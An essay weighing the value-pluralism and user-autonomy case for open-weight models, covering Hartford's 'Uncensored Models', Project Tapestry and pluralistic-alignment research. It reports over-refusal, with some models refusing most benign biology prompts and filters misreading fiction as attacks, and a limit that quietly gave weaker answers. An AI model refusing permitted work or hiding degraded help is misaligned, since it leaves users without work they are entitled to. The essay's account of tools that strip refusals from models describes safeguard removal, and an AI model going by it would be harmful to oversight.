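# The value pluralism and user autonomy argument for open-weight AI models

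## What the argument says and where it came from

The value pluralism and user autonomy argument is a case for publishing the weights of AI language models. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight model*, but people can use a *closed model* only through its owner's service and under its owner's rules. According to the argument, a company that keeps its model closed makes the final decision about what the model treats as right, decent or fit to say, while publishing the weights passes that decision to the communities and individuals who use the model.

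The argument takes two ideas from political philosophy. *Value pluralism* here means the view that reasonable people hold different values and that no single set is right for every model. *User autonomy* is a person's authority to decide what they read, write and do with their own tools.

### How a model gets its values

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with a *base model* trained to predict text from a very wide range of sources. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives the example of a base model that learns to write news articles, 1990s web code and forum posts about romances between fictional characters. Such a model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but ordinary users find it hard to control.

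The next step is *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Each example pairs a request with the kind of answer the developer wants, and the model learns to answer that way. The fine-tuning set for Hermes 3, a family of open-weight models from Nous Research, contained about 390 million tokens (words or pieces of words). About 60% of it was general instructions, and 2.5% was in a category called "steering and alignment".

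Some of the example answers in such sets decline the request. The engineer Eric Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that a model learns *refusals* from these answers, a trained habit of declining certain requests that covers both when to decline and how to word it. He gives an example from a public training set of the time. The request is a word puzzle, framed as a spy story, that asks the solver to hide "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The example answer declines on the grounds that espionage is illegal and unethical. Someone could defend that answer, but it is a judgement, and a model trained on many like it will make similar judgements about requests nobody foresaw.

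*Model values*, the judgements about right, wrong, taste and politics that show in what a model says and declines to say, can also pass from one model to another. Many open-weight models of 2023 were trained on answers that their developers had collected from ChatGPT. OpenAI's choices therefore appeared in other developers' models, and Hartford thought those choices followed American popular culture, American law, and liberal and progressive politics. So even a large number of open-weight models could share one set of values if their developers all trained them on the same model's answers.

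Fine-tuning changes a model's leanings, but the text used to train the base model has already given it some. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' judgements of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of different groups of people. On every task, every base model's judgements were closest to those of white people among the racial groups and college graduates among the education groups. Fine-tuned models varied more. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

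### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can access them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies or see how people use them.

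Customisation matters most to this argument. A group that holds the weights can fine-tune the model toward its own views and can remove refusals through further training or editing. An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that someone has changed so that it rarely or never refuses. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts thousands of them in public repositories.

Some owners of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but Kapoor and colleagues describe this as more expensive and more restrictive, since customers can change only what the owner's system allows. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a model behind a service can also change without notice, while someone who runs a model locally can keep the same version for as long as they like.

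That kind of control can be expensive. The same authors estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at home required at least $200,000 worth of processors. A small model derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's work ran on a personal computer. Publishing the weights in effect permits everyone to run a model, but only people with money and skill, or those content with a smaller model, have the means to do so.

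### Hartford's essay

The best-known early statement of the argument is *Uncensored Models*, published on Hartford's blog on 15 May 2023. Hartford, who makes open-weight models including Dolphin, wrote the essay because people kept asking how he had made his uncensored models. That August, Ollama, which makes software for running models locally, recommended it as a "popular" post in *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023).

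Hartford gives four reasons why uncensored models should exist. The first is cultural. He argues that America is one country among many and has its own factions, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have a model: "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model." He denies that there is one correct alignment (his word for the values and limits that developers train into a model), and adds that even if there were, there would be no reason for it to be OpenAI's.

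He then lists legitimate uses that refusals block. A novelist may need characters who murder and torture, like those in *Game of Thrones*. Adults may want erotic role-play, which is legal whether or not others approve. A curious person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to build one.

The third reason is ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want", Hartford writes, and he compares the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, which all work as their owner wants. This reason applies whether or not the request is a good one, so an owner with a silly or idle question has the same claim as the novelist.

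Hartford's last reason is what he calls composable alignment, the idea that people should add values on top of a model that has none built in. He argues that this requires an unaligned model to start from. This is the weakest of his four reasons. The findings on base models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* suggest that no model is free of leanings to begin with, and a reader commenting on the essay similarly asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer without applying a bias of his own. The ease of customisation also weakens his case. If users can train a model out of its refusals, a community can start from an ordinary model and change what it dislikes. A ready-made uncensored model would save the community work, but it isn't necessary.

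Hartford concedes that it is "unarguably a good thing" for a popular public web chatbot to resist controversial and dangerous questions, and he calls OpenAI's alignment pretty good for general purposes. He therefore objects to refusals that users can't avoid. But if a public service is wrong to explain how to make a bomb, the explanation is presumably just as dangerous when it comes from a model on a laptop, and Hartford doesn't address this. He closes by saying that users are responsible for what they do with the output, as they are with a knife or a car, which assigns blame for harm but doesn't reduce the danger.

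Two days later he published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* (2023), having asked OpenAI's model to explain why he was wrong. The reply contains five objections:

- People can use an unconstrained model to harass others, incite violence or spread misinformation.
- If every interest group deserves a model, so does a hate group.
- Compliance is a poor measure of quality, because a compliant answer may be false or harmful.
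- The toaster is a bad comparison, since AI can affect a whole society and needs some form of accountability.
- Filtering training data is a technical fix for what is partly a social and legal question.

Hartford then asked GPT-4 to defend the essay as well. The defence recommends laws against misuse over limits on the tool, leaves extremists to the police, and notes that people differ over what counts as helpful. Its main analogy is driving, where society sets rules and punishes those who break them. The analogy is awkward because governments also license drivers and regulate cars. Hartford found some validity on both sides and declared his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

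The idea soon took a more technical form in the Hermes 3 report, where Teknium and colleagues describe their models as "neutrally-aligned". They trained the models to follow instructions exactly and to adopt whatever world view is set out in the system prompt, a standing instruction that governs a whole conversation. They think guardrails belong in the applications that people build around a model. Their approach is Hartford's composable alignment without the claim that the underlying model is blank. It still includes the value judgement that a model should defer to whoever writes its instructions. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the neutral label for the next generation, but its own test of refusals counts declining as the correct response in three categories of request.

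### The argument in premises

Hartford's essay is a polemic and runs several claims together. A version that one can test step by step looks like this:

1. A model's answers and refusals embody contestable choices about values.
2. Reasonable people disagree about those choices.
3. Communities and users should make those choices for themselves, unless other people are wronged.
4. Only open weights secure the power to make them.

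Conclusion: capable models should be available with open weights, including versions without refusals.

The scholarly support comes mostly from Kapoor and colleagues, who write that closed models "implicitly impose a monolithic view" of acceptable behaviour, decided by the developer alone. They want such decisions to reflect the people affected and the context of use. Premise 3 goes further, because a company could consult widely, publish its rules and still keep its model closed, taking account of its users without letting them decide.

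Premise 2 is true of many refusals, including the spy puzzle, but doubtful for some others. Even developers who object to moralising models on principle made three exceptions in the Hermes 4 test. If almost everyone agrees with a refusal, disagreement can't be the reason for removing it.

Premise 4 depends on the word "secure". Closed services can offer settings, custom instructions and even fine-tuning, so users of closed models already have some power over the models' values. But that power is not secure, because the owner can reduce it at any time. A defender of the argument has to explain why this dependence on the owner is objectionable even when the owner gives users a lot of control.

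GPT-4's objections do not apply to most of this argument. They include no challenge to the claims that refusals express contestable values and that people disagree about them, and no suggestion that closed models could supply the missing choice. The objections about harassment, hate groups and accountability all concern the exception in premise 3 for *third-party harm*, meaning harm to someone other than the person using the model. The objection about quality is different because the person misled by a false answer is often the user. Refusing on that ground is *paternalism*, which means restricting a person's choices, against their will, for that person's own good.

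The phrase "should be available" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that governments should not forbid companies to publish weights, or that companies that would prefer to keep their weights private should publish them. The premises support the demand on governments more readily, because users' freedom to choose a model's values does not by itself show that any particular company owes them the model.

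### Two strands

Premise 3 mentions communities and users together, and the two make separate claims.

The community strand rests on pluralism. A church, a language community or a political movement wants a model that reflects its own judgements. The best-known advocate of this strand is Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who long led Meta's AI research. The strand does not require models to refuse less. A religious school might want more refusals than OpenAI provides, on different subjects, and might be dismayed if its pupils could switch them off. Pluralism therefore gives little support to the last clause of the conclusion, about versions without refusals, unless composable alignment is sound.

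The individual strand, which includes Hartford's points about legitimate uses and ownership, rests on autonomy and doesn't depend on pluralism. Someone may believe that there is only one true morality and that erotic fiction violates it, yet still hold that no company has the right to enforce that morality on an adult at home. The computer's owner could object to such enforcement even if everyone shared the same values.

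The strands are independent, so an objection can defeat one without weakening the other. Evidence that fine-tuning fails to give communities models that reflect their values would not weaken the novelist's case. If developers nearly eliminated needless refusals, the novelist would have little left to complain about, but the church would still lack its model. The strands can also conflict, because open weights give control to anyone who has a copy. A member who dislikes the community's model can alter it as easily as the community altered the original.

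### Other cases for open weights

Most public advocacy for open weights uses neither strand. Solaiman and colleagues list the usual motives for openness as scientific reproducibility, reliable products, data security and economic diversification. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was debating its response to Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, and that Anthropic was the industry's clearest sceptic of open weights at the frontier. The industry replied with similar arguments. In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and 24 other signatories, including Meta and Microsoft, cite lower costs, competition, customers' control over their data, and security research. They ask policymakers to keep the frontier "plural", by which they mean many developers. The letter uses the word "value" only in the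 commercial sense and does not mention refusals.

These arguments overlap somewhat. Kapoor and colleagues list the power to define acceptable behaviour separately from innovation, science, transparency and competition, but under competition they also discuss cultural homogenisation, which is a pluralist concern. In practice, though, a policy can satisfy one argument and not another. Cheap closed models from a dozen rival companies would address the complaints about price and competition, but all twelve might refuse to help with the same chapter of a novel. Giving vetted scientists access to the weights would meet much of the case from research but wouldn't help the novelist. Conversely, a government that agreed with the whole Nvidia letter could protect open-weight releases and outlaw uncensored versions of them without contradicting anything in the letter.

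## Value pluralism: whether communities can give a model their own values

In arguing for open weights, Yann LeCun told the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026 that AI assistants will soon mediate virtually all the information people consume, so a wide choice of assistants matters as much as a varied press. According to Maddyness, he proposed a free and open base model on which anyone could build an assistant to suit their own language, culture, value system and political views. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026) records LeCun's related warning that if a handful of American and Chinese companies build all the assistants, they will narrow opinion, culture and language everywhere.

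LeCun overstates the case when he calls an open base "the only way" to get this variety. Rival closed assistants could also give users a choice, just as newspapers give a choice to readers who don't own a printing press. But a company has little reason to build an assistant for a community too small to pay for it, and LeCun is probably right that most countries can't afford to train a large model from scratch. The comparison with the press also weakens his case, because a varied press helps a society partly by exposing people to views they don't share, and someone whose only assistant agrees with their politics may come across fewer of them.

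Recent events gave him a better argument. Days before the speech, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models. Nobody can cut off access in this way to a copy of the weights on a server in Paris. The order concerned access, not values, but it clearly shows the insecurity that premise 4 describes. In this case, the threat came from the owner's government.

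### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. The project's partners plan to train one base model together. Each partner may then make its own version, which the project calls a sovereign derivative.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which each partner trains a shared base model further on its own computers with its own data. The partner can then send back the changes to the weights without sending the data. The project reviews these changes, combines them into an improved base and sends that out for another round. A partner can publish its data, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, keep it on its own computers and share only the weight changes, or use it only for its own version. Partners can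 do fine-tuning, cultural training and safety work locally, so a national or religious version would get most of its character from that local work.

The AI Alliance promises in its invitation to founding partners that a partner's value choices "never leak into the shared global base". That promise will be hard to keep completely, because texts about family law or religion contain judgements, and a partner that returns weight changes from training on such texts also returns some of those judgements.

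AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, from September 2026. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained models across four sites without moving any training data. Combining the weights half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had better hardware than the Australian one, finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. In the result most relevant to pluralism, further training on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to values surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The project planned its first small base model and first derivatives for the end of 2026, and an attempt at a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027.

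### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. If R is the set of question-and-answer pairs in which the answer is reasonable, then for a question x the model should output the whole set W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.
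- A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) stresses that it must do so faithfully and not merely imitate the perspective's usual conclusions.
- A *distributional* model gives different answers in the proportions in which a population holds them.

Each of these forms of pluralism requires someone to make a choice. Under Overton pluralism, a person or institution must decide what is reasonable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that distributional pluralism requires someone to pick the population, that existing inequalities have already shaped that population's opinions, and that those opinions change.

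These approaches can differ widely in how many people they suit. Suppose a population splits 55/30/15 over a contested question, and a model suits a person if it gives that person's own answer. A single model that always gives the most common answer suits 55 people in 100. A distributional model represents the population accurately by giving the three answers 55%, 30% and 15% of the time, but its chance of suiting a random person is only 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415. Three models, each tuned for one group, suit everyone. If the smallest group can't afford the tuning and has to use the majority's model, the total falls to 85 in 100.

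But one model that everyone could steer would also suit all 100, and its owner could keep the weights private. The community strand therefore holds only if steering is unreliable or insecure, and if tuning works.

### How training narrows a model's views

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model reflects some of the range of opinion in its training text. Training it as an assistant tends to reduce that range. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) summarises studies in which training on human ratings concentrated a model's survey answers on a few options and made its output more uniform in other tasks.

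The usual method of training models on raters' preferences can turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Developers reward the answers that raters prefer and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and a slight majority of raters prefers one, which gives it a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 10, the model becomes 2.7 times as likely to give that answer as the other. With β at 50, it becomes 148 times as likely.

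Until recently, most of the evidence concerned a model's default answers, which a user might still override with an instruction. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether such instructions still work. The researchers used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural scale such as collectivism to individualism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each end of each of six scales. They kept all the dilemmas about work and family out of training to see whether the effect would spread to new topics.

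With ordinary fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training went on, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the view they had been asked to adopt, and refusal explained little of it. Dierking and colleagues then trained them only to recognise which answer expressed which view. This restored much of the lost ability and left the side they chose by default mostly unchanged.

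This gives some support to the argument for open weights. If a company has trained a model hard toward one side, prompting may not get the model to express a community's view, and the community will need to retrain it. But a community that trains a model hard on its own values will make it less able to argue its dissenters' case. Companies can also do the retraining needed to fix these problems. The experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, so they show that outsiders can retrain a model's values without holding its weights, as long as its owner allows it.

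Other researchers are working on methods that preserve the range of views from the start. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) proposes one, but describes research on matching a population's views as far less developed than research documenting the loss of diversity.

### Experiments with real groups

Dierking and colleagues took their scales from a theory of culture. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, instead varied whose judgements they used to train the model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers used an uncensored model to write the answers so that the raters would see plenty of objectionable ones. They then fine-tuned seven models on ratings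 from one group at a time and compared the results.

Models' scores differed by a few points depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, assigned these scores, so the awareness scores reflect that model's standard, which a community might reasonably reject.

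The way the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than whether the raters were women or men. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while using the majority vote cut it by 15.8. That 8.4-point gap is more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed cut toxicity by 3.9 points. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with one another. A community that wants a model of its own values therefore has to decide how to handle disagreement among its members, and that decision may affect the model more than the choice of community does.

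*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether models can work out a community's preferences from a description. It used 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities, with upvotes as the measure of what each community liked. Each of 17 models received a community profile, a question and about four possible replies. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the community's favourite reply 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Predicting the full spread of opinion was harder, and accuracy was lower for smaller communities.

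This is evidence that steering by description works poorly, which supports tuning. Lin and Wei also fine-tuned a small open-weight model on the communities' preferences, and it simulated individuals' survey answers better than prompting did. Upvotes are a rough measure of values, though, since people also upvote jokes.

### Decentralised alignment

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that, because disagreement about values is lasting, no central institution or small group of labs should decide what a good model is. They want communities to adapt models to their own setting, revise them as norms change, and share oversight among many legitimate bodies. They would replace a company's private specification with something closer to a public constitution, a written set of principles that people can read, criticise and amend. The authors include employees of Google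 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which sell closed models.

Laukkonen and colleagues expect most of the experiments to take place on open-weight models. Developers can release these in forms ranging from a lightly tuned base model to a heavily shaped assistant, so a community can choose how much of the developer's tuning to keep. Closed models would need much better ways to adapt, such as plug-in modules for particular groups, to avoid imposing one set of default values everywhere.

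One modular method trains a model for each community and uses another model to combine their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each community model represents its community well, a strong assumption that is difficult to test. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to rest on values that at least do not rule out liberty and pluralism, so a community that rejects both would not get everything it asked for. They accept that this is a normative choice, and a pluralist can hardly avoid making it.

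### What removing refusals leaves undone

Uncensored models are the most visible product of open weights, but they do little for a community that wants a model with its own values. An uncensored model will answer a question about how a family should divide an inheritance, but it will draw on whatever assumptions about families it already had. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined the datasets developers use at each stage of training and found that explicit cultural signals decline sharply after the first stage. Task-specific material from a few parts of the world dominates the later stages. Removing refusals doesn't add the missing cultural material. Even Hartford's "composable alignment" treats removal only as preparation for adding values later, so a community's values would have to come from the added examples.

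### Values inherited from the base model

Giving a model a community's values is hard. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared models tuned for India with the values of Indian and American respondents. On all four tasks, the Indian models were closer to American culture than to Indian culture, and in some cases regional training had made the match with Indian values worse than in the underlying global model. The average American respondent was closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models were.

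A small experiment by a Tapestry contributor may help to explain such results. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, jneums (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open-weight model, on Arabic Wikipedia articles about law, religion and family, and another on Arabic articles about neutral subjects such as weather and sport. In the base model, the first set of articles moved survey answers toward Egyptian values by 0.051 more than the second, about three times the noise. This is a tiny movement, since Egypt and Sweden are about 1.5 apart on each of the scale's two axes, and the total shift of 0.039 fell short of the 0.05 pass mark that jneums had set in advance. In the version already trained as an assistant, the effect disappeared when jneums repeated the test with different selections of articles.

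That gives Hartford some support, because a community may do better to start with a model that has not had assistant training. However, it would then need a base model, not an assistant with its refusals removed. The training method may matter even more. Although GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, Dierking and colleagues easily changed its choices by training it on dilemmas with the desired answers. Training a model on encyclopaedia articles about a culture may be a poor way to teach it how members of that culture would act. If so, communities can give a model their values, but they have to write down what those values imply in many cases.

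Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Communities that build on Chinese open-weight models have to consider how that requirement has shaped the weights. They can retrain the models, but if political training works as the cultural training did in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, removing a model's refusals to discuss a subject would leave much of the slant, because the model would still be poor at recognising the opposing view. Their repair suggests that more training could recover some of that ability, though their experiments involved choosing between individual and family preferences, which is very different from giving a fair account of a banned subject.

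LeCun's solution is to involve communities earlier. "Most of the world downloads the result", he says on Tapestry's website. "Almost no one shapes the process." This is a good reason to train the base model jointly. LeCun, the best-known advocate of open weights, is also conceding that publishing a finished model gives communities less control over its values than they need.

### Money, skill and who decides

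In its launch statement, the AI Alliance says that projects to build sovereign models face steep barriers in computing power, funding, data and specialised talent. The size of the barrier depends on the model. The Egyptian experiment ran on one or two graphics cards, a small fraction of what the largest open-weight models need to run. Skill may be scarcer than computing power. Several early successes in the experiment turned out to be statistical noise, and a community without a statistician might have wrongly concluded that its model now reflected Egyptian values.

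This happens to the 15 in the invented example. CommunityBench suggests that existing models also understand small groups least, so the groups with the most to gain from tuning may be the least able to do it. Advocates can fairly reply that 85 is better than 55, and that sharing the cost of a base model, as Tapestry intends, leaves each group with less to pay for.

Partners can share the cost of a model without sharing the decisions about it. The AI Alliance acknowledges in its statement that choices about training data, objectives and evaluation usually stay with the institution that first builds an open-weight model. A community that downloads the weights controls its own copy but has no vote on the next release. Tapestry will have a board drawn from its major contributors, which gives a voice to India's national AI programme but probably not to a minority language group within India. Christopher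 Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, puts more weight on what he calls anti-capture, meaning that the design should ensure no partner can lose its model because another has changed strategy. This protects a partner's freedom to leave, which customers of a closed model don't have, but gives the partner no say over what the others do with the shared base.

### One set of categories

Rashid Mushkani argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) that a system can produce varied answers and still impose a single view of the world through its categories. Mushkani distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, variety in what a model produces, from *procedural pluralism*, in which the people affected have authority over the categories, the evidence and the method for combining opinions.

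Mushkani's main example is a project to train an image model to draw inclusive public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part over two years, and participants proposed 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and participants then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. People favoured the tuned model's images more often than the original's, but *LIVS* (2025), which describes the dataset, reports that roughly half of the comparisons were neutral. Mushkani suggests that a neutral answer could mean that the picture showed too little, that the considerations balanced, or that people disagreed in a way no one should force into a preference. The training method could not use these distinctions because it required a preferred and a rejected image in each pair.

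The example comes from images of streets, but the same thing could happen to a church that rates a chatbot's answers for "respect" on a five-point scale someone else wrote. Open weights let the church replace the scale with its own, which the customer of a closed model may not be able to do. Whoever runs the church's training will then choose the new scale, and members who dislike it will need some influence in the church to change it.

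## User autonomy: refusals, paternalism and ownership

The individual strand of the argument concerns what an adult may ask of a model, regardless of what their church or country thinks. It usually rests on the harm principle, stated by the philosopher John Stuart Mill in 1859, which holds that society may compel people against their will only to stop them from harming someone else. Mill wrote that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion. Others may argue or plead with someone who is making a mistake, but may not force them. Mill applied this principle only to adults.

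Mill was writing about compulsion through legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. A company that declines to write something isn't obviously compelling anyone, any more than a ghostwriter who turns down a commission. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, X acts paternalistically towards Y if X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will benefit Y. To show that the first condition can be hard to apply, the entry describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share of the inheritance to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. A ChatGPT user similarly has no claim on OpenAI's model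 beyond what the contract gives.

The comparison weakens if one company's model becomes the main way to find information or get help with writing, because its refusals would then restrict people much as a law does. A law against uncensored models would be compulsion in Mill's sense. If legislators passed it to protect users from themselves, it would be what the encyclopedia calls *impure* paternalism, because it would restrict publishers as well as the users it was meant to protect. The harm principle therefore counts more strongly against a government ban than against a company's rules for its own model.

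### Whom a refusal protects

Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on why the company trained the model to refuse. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a soldier tortures a prisoner, and the model declines because the material might distress her. That refusal is paternalistic, because she is an adult who asked for the scene and nobody else is at risk.

Suppose a man asks a model for help breaking into his former wife's email. Refusing would not be paternalistic, because it would protect her rather than him. The harm principle would permit even compulsion to protect her.

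Suppose a user asks an AI model which party's leaders are more corrupt and gets a polite paragraph about differing opinions. A direct answer would probably have harmed nobody. The company that runs the model is protecting itself from angry customers and hostile politicians. The user can fairly object to poor service or, if the company dominates the market, to its power over political discussion.

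Companies often have mixed motives for refusing. A company might refuse the torture scene because it can't tell the novelist from a child, because it fears bad publicity, or because its staff think such scenes are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that last motive moralism and distinguishes it from paternalism, since a moralist forbids an act for being immoral and need not think the ban benefits anyone. Few corporate refusals would strictly count as paternalism, because the definition requires that X act *only* for Y's benefit.

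Users can't easily tell from a refusal's wording why the model refused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons models give when they refuse and reports that most models mainly gave ethical ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time, while the older GPT-4o usually gave no reason. A moral explanation can make users feel judged even when the refusal is meant to protect someone else, which may be why people call so many refusals paternalistic.

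In June 2026, Anthropic limited how much its new Claude Fable 5 would help with building frontier language models, and its motives were mixed. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company cited both models' growing ability to speed up their own development and its existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models. At first, users whose requests triggered the limits received weaker answers without being told. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic conceded within two days that it had made the "wrong tradeoff" and began sending such requests openly to an older model. A hidden limit is worse for autonomy than an open refusal, whomever it protects, because users who don't know about it can't object or go elsewhere.

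### How often models refuse harmless requests

In everyday use, refusals are uncommon. Beam's developers gave three open-weight models 100,000 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. The collection excludes toxic prompts, but some of the remaining prompts may still have been harmful, so the share of needless refusals was probably lower.

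In some fields, though, refusal is routine. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research and includes twelve benign prompts, each run five times per model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused these 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%. On the full set, which also included non-benign prompts, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro each refused 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never refused. Nova Pro is a closed model, so a company can keep a model's weights private without making it routinely refuse biologists. However, Nova Pro's refusal rate was erratic, rising to 86.7% after one change of framing.

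Twelve prompts is a small sample, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes similar results for Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of a broad set of tasks went to an older model instead.

Many of these blocks come from classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, rather than from the model's own training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic still expected them to stop some "out of an abundance of caution". A more cautious model can also refuse more harmless requests itself. In Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude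 Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

These models refuse requests about biology and cybersecurity most often, and those refusals are meant to protect other people, so the charge of paternalism doesn't fit them. But they also block innocent users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* (2026), wrote that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted ordinary use about 5% of the time, and he thought the vast majority of requests were not malicious. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious and that a filter blocks 50, including that one. Then 49 of the 50 blocked requests, or 98%, are innocent. Blocking that many may be justified to prevent a biological attack but not to prevent a prank. The harm principle permits restrictions that protect others, but it doesn't determine how many innocent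 people a company may obstruct for each guilty one.

Fiction writers run into the same errors. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on interactive storytelling tasks. OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as dangerous "cyber content". In those four cases, a filter misclassified a story as an attack, and nobody had decided that the material would be bad for the writer. A more accurate filter would fix this error without changing who controls the model.

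### What users complain about

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied why people choose open-weight models by reading r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Members criticised the "paternalistic" filters of closed models, and one compared limiting a model for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and defended the role-play as safer than conventional pornography.

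They also had reasons for running a model at home that had nothing to do with refusals. One member's work had broken when a company changed its model without warning. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service, although someone else worked out that a home machine would need to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself.

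The study can't show how common the complaint about filters is. People who are content with ChatGPT have little reason to join a forum about replacing it. The researchers chose the posts with the most comments on each relevant topic, and only 55 of the 134 dealt with openness and the reasons for adopting open models. One researcher sorted all the comments into themes, though the team met regularly to discuss the work. The forum discussions predate the release of the Claude models tested above, so they concern an earlier generation of filters.

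Some users of companion chatbots want more sexual content than they get, and others want less. Among users of Character.AI, a role-play service, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found far more frustration at a lack of sexual content than at an excess of it, and some users described filters that cut replies off midway. But many of the Reddit users in *Technically Love* (2026), a study of people with AI partners, reported unsolicited sexual advances from the chatbot. Autonomy supports both complaints. Removing refusals wouldn't help the second group, who wanted a companion that would hold back when they preferred it to.

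### Power, property and privacy

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), he objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a "stifling intellectual climate". This objection is about values, and it would be much weaker if many companies set different rules. Weidmann also made an argument about power, that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

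The second argument's premise is already partly true. Anthropic trains versions of its models without safeguards for internal testing, and gives vetted outsiders access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser limits. But publishing weights would only partly reduce this inequality, because powerful organisations also have more computers to run models and more skilled people to use them.

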